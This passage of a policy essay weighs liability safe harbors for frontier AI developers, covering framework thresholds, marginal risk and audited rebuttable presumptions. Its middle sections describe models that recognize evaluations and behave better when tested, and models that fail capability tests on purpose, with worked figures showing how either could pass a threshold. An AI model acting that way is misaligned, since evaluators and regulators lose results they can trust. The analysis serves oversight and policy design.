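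The two models from April 2026 show why the wording matters. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks, added safeguards and started a program for vetted users. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network attack but crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic had dropped that category from its framework two months earlier. Anthropic still restricted access to the model, though its framework did not require it to.

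These thresholds would make poor safe harbors, since a company could change them whenever a model approached them. SB 53 may also discourage precise thresholds. According to Anterola and colleagues, the law penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a shared minimum. A developer that promises to act at two successes in ten attempts gives the state a more definite commitment to enforce than one that promises to act on "meaningful" help.

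Developers could also use marginal risk to claim that they stayed under a shared limit on added harm. Marginal risk, which OpenAI's framework considers, is the danger a model adds to what other developers' models already make possible. If five companies release equally dangerous models one after another, the last four can each argue that they added almost no danger. A limit that allowed this argument would protect nearly every developer except the first.

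### Models that recognize a test

A pass mark is useful only if a model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. Anterola and colleagues note that developers' reports increasingly describe models that recognize when they are being evaluated. In some experiments from 2025 and 2026, models wrote in their reasoning that a scenario was probably a test, and they tended to behave better when they wrote this. A model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect laboratory tests.

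Suppose a safe harbor protects a model that takes a dangerous action in no more than 1 percent of test scenarios. In real use, a certain model does so in 4 percent of comparable situations. It recognizes 80 percent of the tests and misbehaves in only 0.1 percent of those. Its measured rate is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 4% = 0.88%

It passes, although its real rate is four times the limit. Adding scenarios of the same kind would only make the 0.88 percent figure more precise.

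A model might also hide an ability by failing on purpose. If it could complete the simulated network attack 60 percent of the time but deliberately failed nine of every ten attempts that would have succeeded, its measured success rate would be 6 percent. It would then have a 54 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Anterola and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain why Claude Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than its predecessor in the biological trials, though chance could also explain it.

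Evaluators can make tests more realistic, keep them secret, look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, and compare test results with records of its behavior after release. None of these methods guarantees that a capable model will behave the same way in tests and after release. Failing a test for dangerous behavior is therefore stronger evidence than passing one. Punishing dishonest developers would not solve the problem, because a developer may not know that its model behaves differently when tested.

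### Rebuttable protection with an outside audit

If passing a test conclusively protected a developer from liability, the victims of a catastrophe would go without compensation even if the catastrophe proved that the test was wrong. Under a rebuttable presumption, a developer that passed an outside audit would count as having taken reasonable care, but victims could still win by showing that it had not.

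The audit would have to cover access as well as capability. For a model available only to vetted customers, Anterola and colleagues list what auditors would need to measure:

- how often identity checks accept someone they should reject
- how often users get around monitoring or talk the model out of refusing
- how easily outsiders can take over accounts or steal the model
- whether banned users can buy access through someone else

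Auditors can test part of this directly. If they make 200 realistic attempts to gain forbidden help and all fail, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 1.5 percent, which happens to match the exposure target in the cyber calculation. If one attempt succeeds, they need about 320 attempts in total to support the same bound. Real attackers may be more skilled than the auditors, so the result holds only for the methods the auditors tried.

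Victims should be able to defeat the presumption by proving that the developer withheld information from the auditor, changed the model or its safeguards after the audit, or knew of a danger that the audit missed. The developer should be treated as knowing about dangers described in published research, unlike under the "actual knowledge" condition for health records. To answer the objection that victims lack access to a developer's internal evidence, the law could require the developer to keep its test results and usage records and disclose them in a lawsuit. A developer that lost or deleted these records would forfeit the presumption.

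Developers might not think such limited protection is worth the cost of an audit. In the delivery fleet example, weak protection changed the behavior of only the company that was already the most careful. The problem is smaller if audits are compulsory, because developers have to take part anyway and the presumption is needed only to reward a good result. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would require large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to third-party audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

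Auditors also need independence. If developers choose and pay them, a strict auditor will lose customers. Some New York employers paid for hiring audits and then declined to publish the unfavorable results. A regulator could assign the auditor, choose undisclosed tests and receive the report directly. Anterola and colleagues point out that no existing body can require such audits against a shared minimum standard and punish companies that fail, though the arrangements under the EU's code of practice could develop in that direction.

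The presumption should expire after a fixed period or a major update, because a test of April's model is weak evidence about October's model. It should also apply only to the dangers that the audit measured, so a developer that passed a cyber audit would have no protection from a suit over a biological attack. Until evaluators have a validated test for biological risk, courts would have to decide what reasonable care requires without a numerical limit.
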